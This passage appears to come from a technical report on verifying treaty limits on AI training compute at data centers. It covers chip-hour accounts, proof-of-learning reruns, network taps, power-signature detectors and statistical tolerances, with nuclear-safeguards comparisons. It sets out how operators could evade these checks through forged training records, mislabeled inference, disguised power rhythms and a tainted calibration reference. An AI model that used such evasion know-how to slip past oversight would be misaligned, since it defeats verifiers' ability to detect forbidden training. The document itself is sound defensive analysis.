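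**Non-AI work** has no parameters or tokens to put into a formula. Apart from moving such work to other processors or rerunning samples of it, Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same task with a neural network, which the verifier could check like other AI work. The verifier could also classify jobs from their code or the way they move data. The operator could let inspectors see all of a job that isn't sensitive, such as a public weather simulation.

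### What counts as one run

An agreement that limits the size of training runs has to define which operations belong to a run. The European Union has already had to do this, because its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would count only computing that directly updates the final model or produces training material specific to it. They leave out failed experiments, and recommend leaving out synthetic data (text that another model wrote for use in training) if developers could reuse it elsewhere. They acknowledge that leaving out synthetic data is in tension with the AI Act, which lists generating it as part of training. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) counts private synthetic data, including any the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100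 count. The guidelines exclude failed experiments, repeated operations and the training of any "teacher" model that the final model learned from.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that such exclusions are loopholes. It would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned versions and teacher models. For example, DeepSeek-V3's reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model it learned from. The paper exempts resources that other developers provide for free and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to justify these exemptions in an itemized report.

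Suppose the model trained at Site A was part of a larger project. The final run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer spent another 2.3 × 10^25 on related work over several months:

| Work (10^25 FLOP) | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training a teacher model | – | – | 1.0 |
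| Failed experiments | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

With a limit of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the project would be legal under two of these definitions and illegal under the third. The definitions can also give totals that are much further apart. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP rather than the combined 10^26. They accept that a developer could use their rule to hide computing, but know of no evidence that anyone does so.

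There are also rules for when further training makes a new model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, an article by the London law firm Slaughter and May, explains that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained at Site A, that threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 for an entire run.

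The chip-hour account has to include the computation that these definitions exclude. At 40 percent utilization, the extra 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the example would take about 16 million chip-hours, whether or not the law treats it as part of the run. If the operator left those chip-hours out, they would appear as an unexplained difference. A verifier therefore needs an even broader count than the one Casper and colleagues recommend, because the safety work they exempt also uses chip-hours. The verifier can then apply the agreement's definition to decide whether any run was too large.

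Some shortcuts that make sense for the EU would also be too loose for this purpose. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. For a project of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that could be 7 million chip-hours. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, which is 10.5 million chip-hours for Site A's run. It also counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so a verifier who received only the total reported under EU rules could not convert it into chip-hours.

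### Cloud records as a second count

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many it supplied and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these companies already collect data for commercial reasons on chip types, chip-hours, network connections and power.

Avellar and Grunewald propose using these records for "compute provisioning audits." The cloud company would collect each customer's allocation logs and billing records, then estimate the customer's total FLOP from the number of chips, their active time, peak rate and utilization. It would add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours it billed. Large customers could split their work among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold, so the companies would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald rate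 the method as moderately effective but relatively invasive.

Suppose Site A's owner rented chips to the developer of the declared model and billed it for 37 million chip-hours. The developer declares that its run took 35.1 million. The other 1.9 million might be time the developer reserved but didn't use, or it might have gone to another job. The verifier can ask for the allocation log, which should list which chips were used and when, and compare it with those chips' power readings.

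Billing records are good evidence of how many hours a customer paid for, but not of how many operations its chips performed. If the cloud company can't measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a default figure. With a default of 40 percent, 37 million chip-hours would be 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and with 30 percent they would be 4.0 × 10^25. The verifier can therefore use the records to confirm the chip-hours in Site A's account, but has to find out separately how efficiently the developer used the chips. Avellar and Grunewald also propose reports only twice a year, which would be too infrequent for a monthly account.

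Erben and colleagues point out that cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. If Site A's owner trained its own models, there might be no invoices. The verifier would have to rely on internal scheduling logs, which the owner could alter along with its declaration.

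## Checking that the declared work is what ran

Site A's account can close even if one of its entries has the wrong label. The operator declares 30 million chip-hours of inference. Suppose only 25 million went to answering users and the other 5 million to the secret training run from the earlier example. All the chips are in their racks, the meters show roughly the energy that 30 million working chip-hours should use, and the total still comes to 72 million, so the unexplained difference is zero.

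A verifier can test the label in two ways. The first, called re-execution, is to run part of the declared work again on hardware it trusts and see whether the results match. The second is to measure the chips from outside and check whether they behaved as they would when doing the declared work.

### Rerunning samples of the work

Training changes a model in many small steps, so a developer who saves copies of the model along the way leaves a trail that someone else can retrace. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed using this trail to settle disputes over who owns a model, a method they called proof-of-learning. The owner keeps the saved copies, known as checkpoints, along with the training settings and the data in the order the model saw it. A checker picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second, and compares the result with the saved copy.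 They match if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

where W is the saved checkpoint, W′ is the repeated one, ‖W′ − W‖ is the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance for error.

Shavit based the monitoring scheme described earlier on this method. The chips would save their copies at random moments, so that the operator couldn't swap in a harmless model just beforehand. The operator would also give the verifier a hash of its full training record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does, but can't be turned back into the original. The operator would therefore have to commit to its account of the training before knowing which parts the verifier would check. The two sides would open the record only on a "trusted cluster," a small group of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection.

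The amount of work to repeat depends on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. Suppose that 5 percent of the record of Site A's declared training run is false. As with missing chips, 59 random picks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment:

| Segments in the record | Time between checkpoints | Storage (petabytes) | Chip-hours to rerun 59 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 minutes | 1 | 2.07 million |
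| 10,000 | 4.3 minutes | 10 | 207,000 |
| 100,000 | 26 seconds | 100 | 20,700 |

The storage figures allow 2 bytes for each of the model's 500 billion parameters. Real checkpoints would be larger, because a rerun also needs the running averages that most training methods keep. With 10,000 segments, the verifier could do its reruns in a month on 288 H100s, using about 0.6 percent as many chip-hours as the original run. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent overhead.

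Inference is easier to sample, because each batch of answers can be rerun on its own. If the operator had invented the records for 5 million of the 30 million inference chip-hours, one batch in six would have a false record, and a random sample of 17 batches would have a 95 percent chance of including one.

### Forged records

These sample sizes are sufficient only if a rerun exposes every false segment it covers. Shavit left open how to detect forged records. Proof-of-learning was designed to stop forgery by someone who had only the finished model and the unordered data, and other researchers have found ways around the original version. An operator hiding a forbidden run knows the whole history of its model and might be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the run.

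Baker and colleagues would combine reruns with further tests that a genuine record should pass and a forged one might not:

- The model starts from random values that the verifier can check.
- The training data comes in a random order that the operator did not choose.
- Each checkpoint shows the usual signs of having memorized the data it saw most recently.
- The model does not change abruptly between checkpoints.
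- The code has the normal structure of a training program.

Some of these tests take little enough compute to run on every segment. Full coverage matters if a forger has joined parts of two genuine runs, because the record is then false only at the join. A sample of 59 out of 10,000 segments would have a 0.6 percent chance of including the join.

Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses. A random data order is also impossible in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during training. The verifier has an advantage because it can keep some of its tests secret until the operator has handed over the hashes. Shavit compares this with the IAEA, which does not disclose all its methods. The balance also helps by limiting the spare computing available for a forgery.

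### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Even when a declaration is true, a rerun may not match the original digit for digit, because computers round their results and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in whatever order they become available, so the order can change from one run to the next. In inference, a tiny difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. In training, the differences build up with each step, which is another reason to keep the segments short.

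Baker and colleagues think exactly repeatable inference is feasible. The operator would record the seeds of its random number generators and use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order. In some mixture-of-experts models, which part of the model handles a request depends on the other requests in its batch, so the verifier would have to rerun the whole batch. If the results still differed by a large amount, the verifier could repeat the computation to rule out a rare hardware error.

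Exact repetition is harder for training on GPUs, because fixing the order of operations slows it somewhat. It is possible on other hardware, and Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on a fully repeatable system. Without exact repetition, the verifier has to choose a tolerance, ε. If ε is too small, honest operators will fail the test, and if it is too large, a forger can make larger changes to the record without failing. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which hardware noise was small compared with the signs of a false record, but these experiments cover only some kinds of training.

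### Recording the traffic between machines

Shavit's scheme relies on software and security features inside the chips. Shavit acknowledges that an operator with unlimited access to a chip can defeat those features, and proposes that inspectors check the chips for physical damage. Another option is to use devices called network taps to record the data that passes between machines.

Baker and colleagues find this check difficult at every level. Individual chips exchange terabytes of data per second over proprietary connections, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Links between servers are easier to tap but carry about 100 gigabytes per second. At that rate a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample or process the data immediately. Nobody has worked out how to prove from the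 captured data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, would place the taps at the boundary of a group of servers, where there is much less traffic. The system would work as follows:

1. The tap computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves the group and sends the verifier only the hashes.
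2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part of it was, such as a user's request or a file download.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data center.
4. Computers from the operator, the verifier and a third party each rerun the work. They release a result only if they agree.

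Neither side needs to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters, which can be just two glass fibers fused together, copy every outgoing signal so both sides see exactly what is sent. For the reruns, the verifier can use fast AI chips it does not trust. Its own simple computer gives those chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so a rigged chip would not have that result to copy.

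The design suits inference best, because requests and answers cross the boundary of a group of a few hundred chips. In training, most of the data moves between the chips, so the boundary would have to enclose the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much heavier internal traffic. A secret training job inside a group might also send very little across the boundary, so Cankaya adds an account of the chips' time and optional checks on what is in their memory.

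The system has been designed but not built. Cankaya aims to keep its cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. Meeting that target depends partly on the makeup of traffic at a real AI data center. Some of that traffic comes from maintenance and file management, and the verifier may not be able to reproduce it.

Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every use of a model, and argues that totals, or the split between training and inference, give little information about whether a state is following detailed rules. That is true if an agreement bans particular uses of AI. But if it only limits the size of training runs, as in Site A's case, a verifier that could reliably tell training from inference would have much of what it needs.

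### The rhythm of training in a site's power use

When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between calculating together and pausing to exchange updates, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve users don't have this steady rhythm, because requests keep joining and leaving the queue.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulated power readings to test whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In each simulation, either training or inference took up 90 percent of the computing load, with smaller training jobs in the background.

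The rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when one chip overheats and the others wait for it. The researchers therefore divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strong each frequency was in every piece. A program then looked for a strong frequency that moved only gradually from one piece to the next. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of recordings with inference as the main job would trigger an alarm.

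The method detected at least 96 percent of the training recordings when the operator did not try to hide the training. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Latif and colleagues took one-minute readings, which are frequent enough for adding up energy but far too infrequent for this method.

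A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per recording would be impractical, since a month contains 8,640 five-minute periods and an honest site would set off about 86 alarms. The researchers therefore also combined the evidence from successive recordings and aimed for a false alarm in no more than 0.1 percent of day-long observations of honest sites. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, they got three false alarms.

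They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Most barely affected the method. The most successful hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it within a day. Longer observation would not have caught most of the rest, because the evidence against them did not grow over time. In a small experiment on a real chip, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. If that held at full scale, a secret run of 5 million chip-hours at Site A would achieve as much as an undisguised run of 2.6 million.

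The cost estimate may not hold for larger models, because the researchers measured it on a model with only 30 million parameters. The simulation's training half uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If the operator used batteries to smooth out the rhythm in power draw, a meter on the batteries would show them charging and discharging in time with it.

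A detection shows only that something at the site has a regular cycle, which may not be training. Some inference jobs process large batches at regular intervals, and the power controls on one chip the researchers measured also produced a regular cycle. Even when the cycle does come from training, permitted and forbidden training have the same one. Site A's declared run occupies about 48,800 chips all month, so a meter on the whole site would detect training whether or not there was also a secret run.

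The verifier would have to meter the halls used for inference separately. The secret run, spread over the whole month, would need about 6,900 of the roughly 41,700 chips in those halls, or 17 percent. The smallest share the researchers tested was slightly higher, at 20 percent. Meters on individual halls would make the run easier to find if the operator had concentrated it in one or two of them.

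### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Sensors closer to the chips can pick up more detail. In November 2026, Kimpson published the first known test of a method that learns only what the declared work looks like and treats anything else as suspicious. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden work and does not have to predict how an operator might disguise it.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other activity. A program learned the patterns of idling and inference from five-second pieces of the recording. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the pieces that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

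The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but almost all of that time was idle and only about 29 minutes was inference. It raised no alarms during inference, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one per 8.8 hours would be far too many at a large site. With a monitor on every chip, Site A would have about 8 million false alarms a month. A verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large secret run should cause, but nobody has tested that.

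The reference recording of the declared work is the weak point. If it leaves out a permitted activity, the failure is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor raised an alarm for nearly the whole time the chip was idle. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor learns to accept training, and its alarm rate during honest work doesn't change. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration data made the monitor miss the best-hidden training completely.

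Kimpson compares this with inspecting nuclear warheads against a reference warhead, where the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine. Inspectors would need to witness the recording of the reference. The recording would also need to be spread over several days, because with a reference from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of inference on other days. Inspectors should also run known training from time to time to check that it triggers the alarm. This training has to be hard to distinguish from the declared work, because the compromised monitor still caught ordinary training, so an easy test would not reveal that it was compromised.

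An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a violation.

Two other 2026 studies, which Kimpson summarizes, took the more common approach of teaching a program from examples of both training and other work:

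| Study | Measurement | Source of the data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power use of a whole site | Simulation | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training recordings |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one chip | One H200 running one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one chip | Real recordings | 97% accuracy |
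| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own power and activity readings | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy |

Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent, and Rahman and Tajdari's to 43 percent, on some disguises that their programs had not seen before. A second test, which looked for individual updates to the model, brought Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98 percent. Kimpson did not record the disguise that caused these drops, so Kimpson's higher result does not show that learning only the declared work is better. Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from the operator's own chips, which a verifier may not trust.

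All the real recordings are of individual chips, and the only test of a whole site is a simulation. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about one three-thousandth the size of the model at Site A. A commercial site would also serve many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to cover all of them. Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might take one sensor per chip, or 100,000 at Site A. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

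### The label and the size

Reruns and physical signatures test the label on an entry in the account, while the balance tests its size. They would respond differently to four kinds of false declaration at Site A:

| What the operator did | Balance | Reruns | Physical signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 5 million chip-hours and invented inference records to cover them | Closes | Do not match | Looks like training |
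| Trained for 5 million chip-hours and claimed that its genuine inference had taken longer than it did | Closes if the verifier accepts the declared utilization | Match | Looks like training |
| Replaced the declared training run with a different one of the same size | Closes | Do not match | May look the same |
| Trained for 5 million chip-hours and left them out of the declaration | 5 million chip-hours unexplained | Match | Looks like training |

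In the second case, every answer the verifier reruns is genuine. A match shows that the operator did the work, but not that it took 30 million chip-hours instead of 25 million. Signatures can also help check the number of chip-hours if the verifier counts the hours during which chips showed the expected pattern, as in option C.

An operator could also exaggerate a genuine job by declaring it more than once or by submitting code with extra steps that the chips never ran. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier search for near-duplicates and examine the code for steps that do not affect the result. They expect the unnecessary steps to be the hardest to detect.

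## Setting error tolerances

The verifier can only estimate how many chip-hours each kind of work took, so it needs a tolerance, the largest unexplained difference it will accept without follow-up. Honest operators will face constant investigations if the tolerance is too small, but a state can train a forbidden model without exceeding it if it is too large.

### How errors combine

The usual measure of an error's typical size is the standard deviation, written σ. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and about 95 percent fall within two.

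Site A's balance combines three estimates: training, inference, and idle or failed time. If their errors are independent, one may be too high while another is too low, so the total error is usually smaller than the sum of the three. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

Assume that one standard deviation is 10 percent for training and for inference, and 5 percent for idle time:

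| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Assumed error | Standard deviation (millions) | Share of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35.1 | 10% | 3.51 | 57% |
| Inference | 30.0 | 10% | 3.00 | 42% |
| Idle or failed | 6.9 | 5% | 0.35 | 1% |
| Unexplained difference | | | 4.63 | 100% |

The unexplained difference therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.6 million chip-hours, or 6.4 percent of the 72 million available. This treats the available chip-hours as exact, but a 1 percent error in the chip count would raise the standard deviation to only 4.7 million.

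The percentages are assumptions, because nobody has tested how accurately a verifier with full access to a site could estimate these entries. For training, the evidence described earlier leaves a wide range. Erben and colleagues found that two public estimates of a run's size differed by an average factor of 1.4, while the daily variation in Meta's training speed was 1 to 2 percent. No comparable evidence exists for inference, and 10 percent may be optimistic because demand changes from hour to hour. The 5 percent for idle time matches the error in the chips' own power readings. Rack meters would be more accurate, but the operator's log may miss short gaps between jobs.

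### Random and systematic errors

Whether errors cancel depends on their cause. Shoman gives the model that nuclear inspectors commonly use:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is a random error, which changes with every measurement, such as the flicker in a scale's readings. The term s is a systematic error, which stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument, such as when a scale always reads 1 percent high.

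Suppose Site A's inference consists of 100 jobs of 300,000 chip-hours each, or 30 million in total, and the verifier's estimate for each job is off by 10 percent, or 30,000 chip-hours. If the errors are random, the high and low estimates largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √100 × 30,000 = 300,000 chip-hours, or 1 percent. But if the verifier used the same wrong utilization figure for every job, the errors are all in the same direction and add up to 3 million chip-hours, or 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the total is therefore realistic only if most of it is systematic.

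Repeating a measurement reduces only the random part of its error. Suppose the 10 percent error for training consists of a random error of 8 percent and a systematic error of 6 percent (√(8² + 6²) = 10). The verifier could time the operator's code ten times on its own chips and average the results, which would cut the random error to 2.5 percent and the total to 6.5 percent. If the systematic error arises because the test cluster always runs slightly faster than Site A, even a thousand timings would not bring the total below 6 percent.

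Power data has a similar limit. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter in their study of the A100 chip. Even with the strictest additional checks, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9 percent of the chip's peak capacity. At Site A, that share would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month, and more readings would not reduce it.

In nuclear accounts, some systematic errors cancel because the same instrument measures the stock at the start and end of the period. Sandia National Laboratories includes a term for this in its formula for the standard deviation of MUF. In the invented fuel plant, a scale that reads 0.5 percent high would add 0.60 kg to the opening inventory and 0.64 kg to the closing one, so MUF would be wrong by only 0.04 kg. Chip-hours do not carry over from one month to the next, so errors in an AI account do not cancel in this way.

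Systematic errors can also affect several entries at once. If the verifier has the wrong peak rate for the H100, its estimates for training and inference will both be too high or both too low. In the worst case, the two errors would add up to 6.5 million chip-hours, rather than the 4.6 million expected if they were independent.

### False alarms and missed violations

An honest site's unexplained difference is zero on average, but it varies with the errors. On a bell-shaped curve, 5 percent of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If the verifier accepts false alarms in 5 percent of honest balances, it can set the tolerance at that point:

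tolerance = 1.645 × 4.63 million ≈ 7.6 million chip-hours

Now suppose Site A's operator secretly diverts 7.6 million chip-hours. The unexplained difference will be 7.6 million on average, so half the time errors will push it below the tolerance and the verifier will miss the diversion. To detect a diversion 95 percent of the time, the verifier can afford only a 5 percent chance that the result falls below the tolerance. The diversion must therefore be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

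smallest reliably detectable diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29σ

For Site A, this is about 15 million chip-hours, enough for 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) traces the same multiple of 3.29 to a formula the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that material accounting could be expected to detect.

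The verifier can choose a different balance between the two kinds of mistake:

| Tolerance (million chip-hours) | False alarms per honest balance | Chance of detecting the secret run of 5 million | Diversion detected 95% of the time (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84σ = 3.9 | 20% | 59% | 11.5 |
| 1.645σ = 7.6 | 5% | 29% | 15.2 |
| 2σ = 9.3 | 2.3% | 18% | 16.9 |
| 3σ = 13.9 | 0.13% | 3% | 21.5 |

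Burr, Bonner and colleagues describe nuclear systems that raise an alarm at two to three standard deviations (*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*). At three standard deviations, the verifier would almost never notice the secret run. But false alarms add up across sites. If 100 honest sites closed their accounts every month, a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about 60 false alarms a year, while a tolerance of three standard deviations would produce one or two.

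Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching diversion, as people accept stricter screening at airports. Whether an AI agreement should do the same depends on how much work it takes the verifier to resolve an alarm. Looking up a job log may take an hour. But if each alarm required an inspection, a 20 percent false alarm rate at 100 sites would mean 240 inspections a year, which would be a serious burden.

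### When the error sizes are uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the verifier knows σ. If Site A's true errors were twice as large as assumed, an honest operator would exceed the tolerance of 7.6 million chip-hours about one month in five, instead of one in twenty.

Underestimating errors is common in nuclear inspections. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to estimate an instrument's error: adding up every known source of error, or comparing actual measurements of the same items. The second method often gives a larger figure, and the gap is called "dark uncertainty." One reason for the gap is that inspectors use detectors in plants where conditions vary and the items differ from those used for calibration. For drums of uranium oxide, Burr and colleagues report a random error of 2 to 4 percent from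 actual measurements, compared with up to about 1 percent from adding up known sources.

A verifier of AI agreements would have no past inspections to learn from, so it would have to base its first error estimates on known sources of error. It should expect these estimates to be too low. For example, timing code on a small test cluster could understate the error in real use, just as calibrating a detector on unusually clean samples could.

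Even a few inspections would give only a rough estimate of the measurement errors. Burr and colleagues consider an inspector who has ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections, with random and systematic errors of equal size. If the inspector uses the standard multiple of 1.65, there is only a 38 percent chance that the real false alarm rate is 5 percent or less. To be 99 percent sure of keeping the rate within 5 percent, the inspector would need a multiple of 2.94. If systematic errors were four times as large as random ones, the inspector would need a multiple of 4.23, because three inspections provide little information about an error that changes only between inspections.

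Their figures concern differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements, not a whole balance. But if a multiple of 2.94 were appropriate for Site A, the tolerance would be 13.6 million chip-hours, and the smallest reliably detectable diversion would rise from 15 million to 21 million. Before setting a final tolerance, the verifier could run a trial period to help estimate the errors, closing accounts without acting on them. The operator would have a reason to exaggerate its errors during the trial, though, since larger apparent errors would lead to a larger tolerance.

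The bell-shaped curve is another assumption. Burr and colleagues justify it for nuclear plants by noting that a balance combines many measurements, which tends to produce such a curve. The justification is weaker for Site A, where almost all of the error in the balance comes from two estimates. Unusually large differences could therefore be more common there than the curve predicts.

### Is Site A's tolerance small enough?

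A diversion of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP is 22 times the limit on training runs in the MIRI draft and about half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models date from 2025 and were close to the frontier at the time. Site A's operator could train either one, and the verifier would have less than a 95 percent chance of noticing.

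Comparing it with the largest runs of 2026 is harder because developers publish few figures. Even in 2025, Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some models. Current frontier runs may well be larger than 10^26 FLOP. The account is accurate enough to rule out a secret run of that size at Site A in one month, but much too inaccurate to enforce the MIRI draft's limit.

The verifier can improve it most by reducing the largest errors:

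| Change | σ (million chip-hours) | Smallest reliably detectable diversion (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Halve the idle-time error, to 2.5% | 4.62 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Halve the inference error, to 5% | 3.83 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Halve the training error, to 5% | 3.49 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Halve both training and inference errors | 2.33 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Reduce both to 1% | 0.58 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

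Improving the measurement of training helps most at first, but the gain is limited unless the measurement of inference improves too. Measuring idle time better would make almost no difference at this stage, because the errors are squared and the largest ones therefore dominate σ². Once the errors for training and inference are both down to 1 percent, idle time accounts for more than a third of σ², and better meters for it become worthwhile.

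The verifier would have to reduce the training and inference errors to about 3.2 percent to detect the secret run of 5 million chip-hours reliably. That may be possible if physical signatures let the verifier count the hours of each job directly. Detecting a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require all three errors to be below half a percent, about the error of an ordinary electricity meter. No published method comes close to that accuracy for training or inference.

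Closing the account more often would help detect sudden diversions. If the errors stayed the same in percentage terms, a weekly account at Site A would have a standard deviation of 1.1 million chip-hours. The secret run of 5 million chip-hours would almost certainly exceed the tolerance if it were all done in one week, whereas the monthly account has a 29 percent chance of revealing it. If the run were spread evenly over the month, weekly accounts would make it neither easier nor harder to detect, and the same is true of slow losses of plutonium. Sandia National Laboratories cites work by Burr and Hamada showing that this remains true when errors are systematic.

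Lyman notes that weekly inventories would also let a large plutonium plant detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But staff need about a week to clean out and measure the equipment for each inventory, so the plant would never operate. Site A could close a weekly account from meters and logs while its chips kept running.

### The effect of scale

A small percentage error can be a very large amount of computing. Earlier, Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that, running for a year at 40 percent utilization, would do

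202,000 × 8,760 hours × 1.424 × 10^18 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is 50 times Site A's declared run and 2,500 times the MIRI draft's limit. With the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, one percent would be about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

How fast the error grows depends on whether it is random or systematic. A stock of 20.2 million would fill 202 sites the size of Site A. Suppose a verifier added up their monthly accounts, each with a standard deviation of 6.4 percent:

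| Accounts combined | Smallest reliably detectable diversion if errors are independent (FLOP) | If all sites have the same error (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 202 sites | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^27 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error falls to 0.45 percent of the total, but the amount of computing that could go unnoticed still grows 14-fold. If the verifier used the same wrong utilization figure everywhere, that amount would grow 202-fold. A limit on training runs stays the same however many chips exist, so an account has to become more accurate in percentage terms as the stock of chips grows.

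### Experience at large plutonium plants

Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades. Lyman's main example is the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 3.29 rule to it, assuming a measurement error of 1 percent and one inventory a year. He found that the smallest reliably detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The alarm threshold would be half that amount. If someone took one significant quantity, 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

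Miller's figure covers only the annual balance, but Rokkasho's designers also planned to use more frequent checks. Lyman's 2005 paper, a draft by a critic of reprocessing, leaves a full review of those checks for later. However, Lyman found no report claiming that the plant could meet the IAEA's detection goals, and in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent for such plants.

At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder began sticking to the equipment soon after the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the accounts were short by about 69 kg. The operator and experts from Los Alamos National Laboratory had built a system to measure the residue inside the equipment, but its error was about 15 percent, which is more than 10 kg on 69 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

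The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder. The operator refused until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the shortfall public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the shortfall was below 10 kg.

A small recurring loss could build up in the same way at a data center. If restarts took 2 percent more of Site A's training time than the verifier allowed for, 700,000 chip-hours would be unaccounted for each month, which is well within the tolerance. After a year, the total would reach 8.4 million. Unlike the powder, those chip-hours could not be recovered and measured.

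A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel it received. This was nearly 3 percent of the total, or about 25 significant quantities. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. Comparing a training run's calculated size with its measured chip-hours is similar, because one side is an estimate that the operator can often revise after a gap appears.

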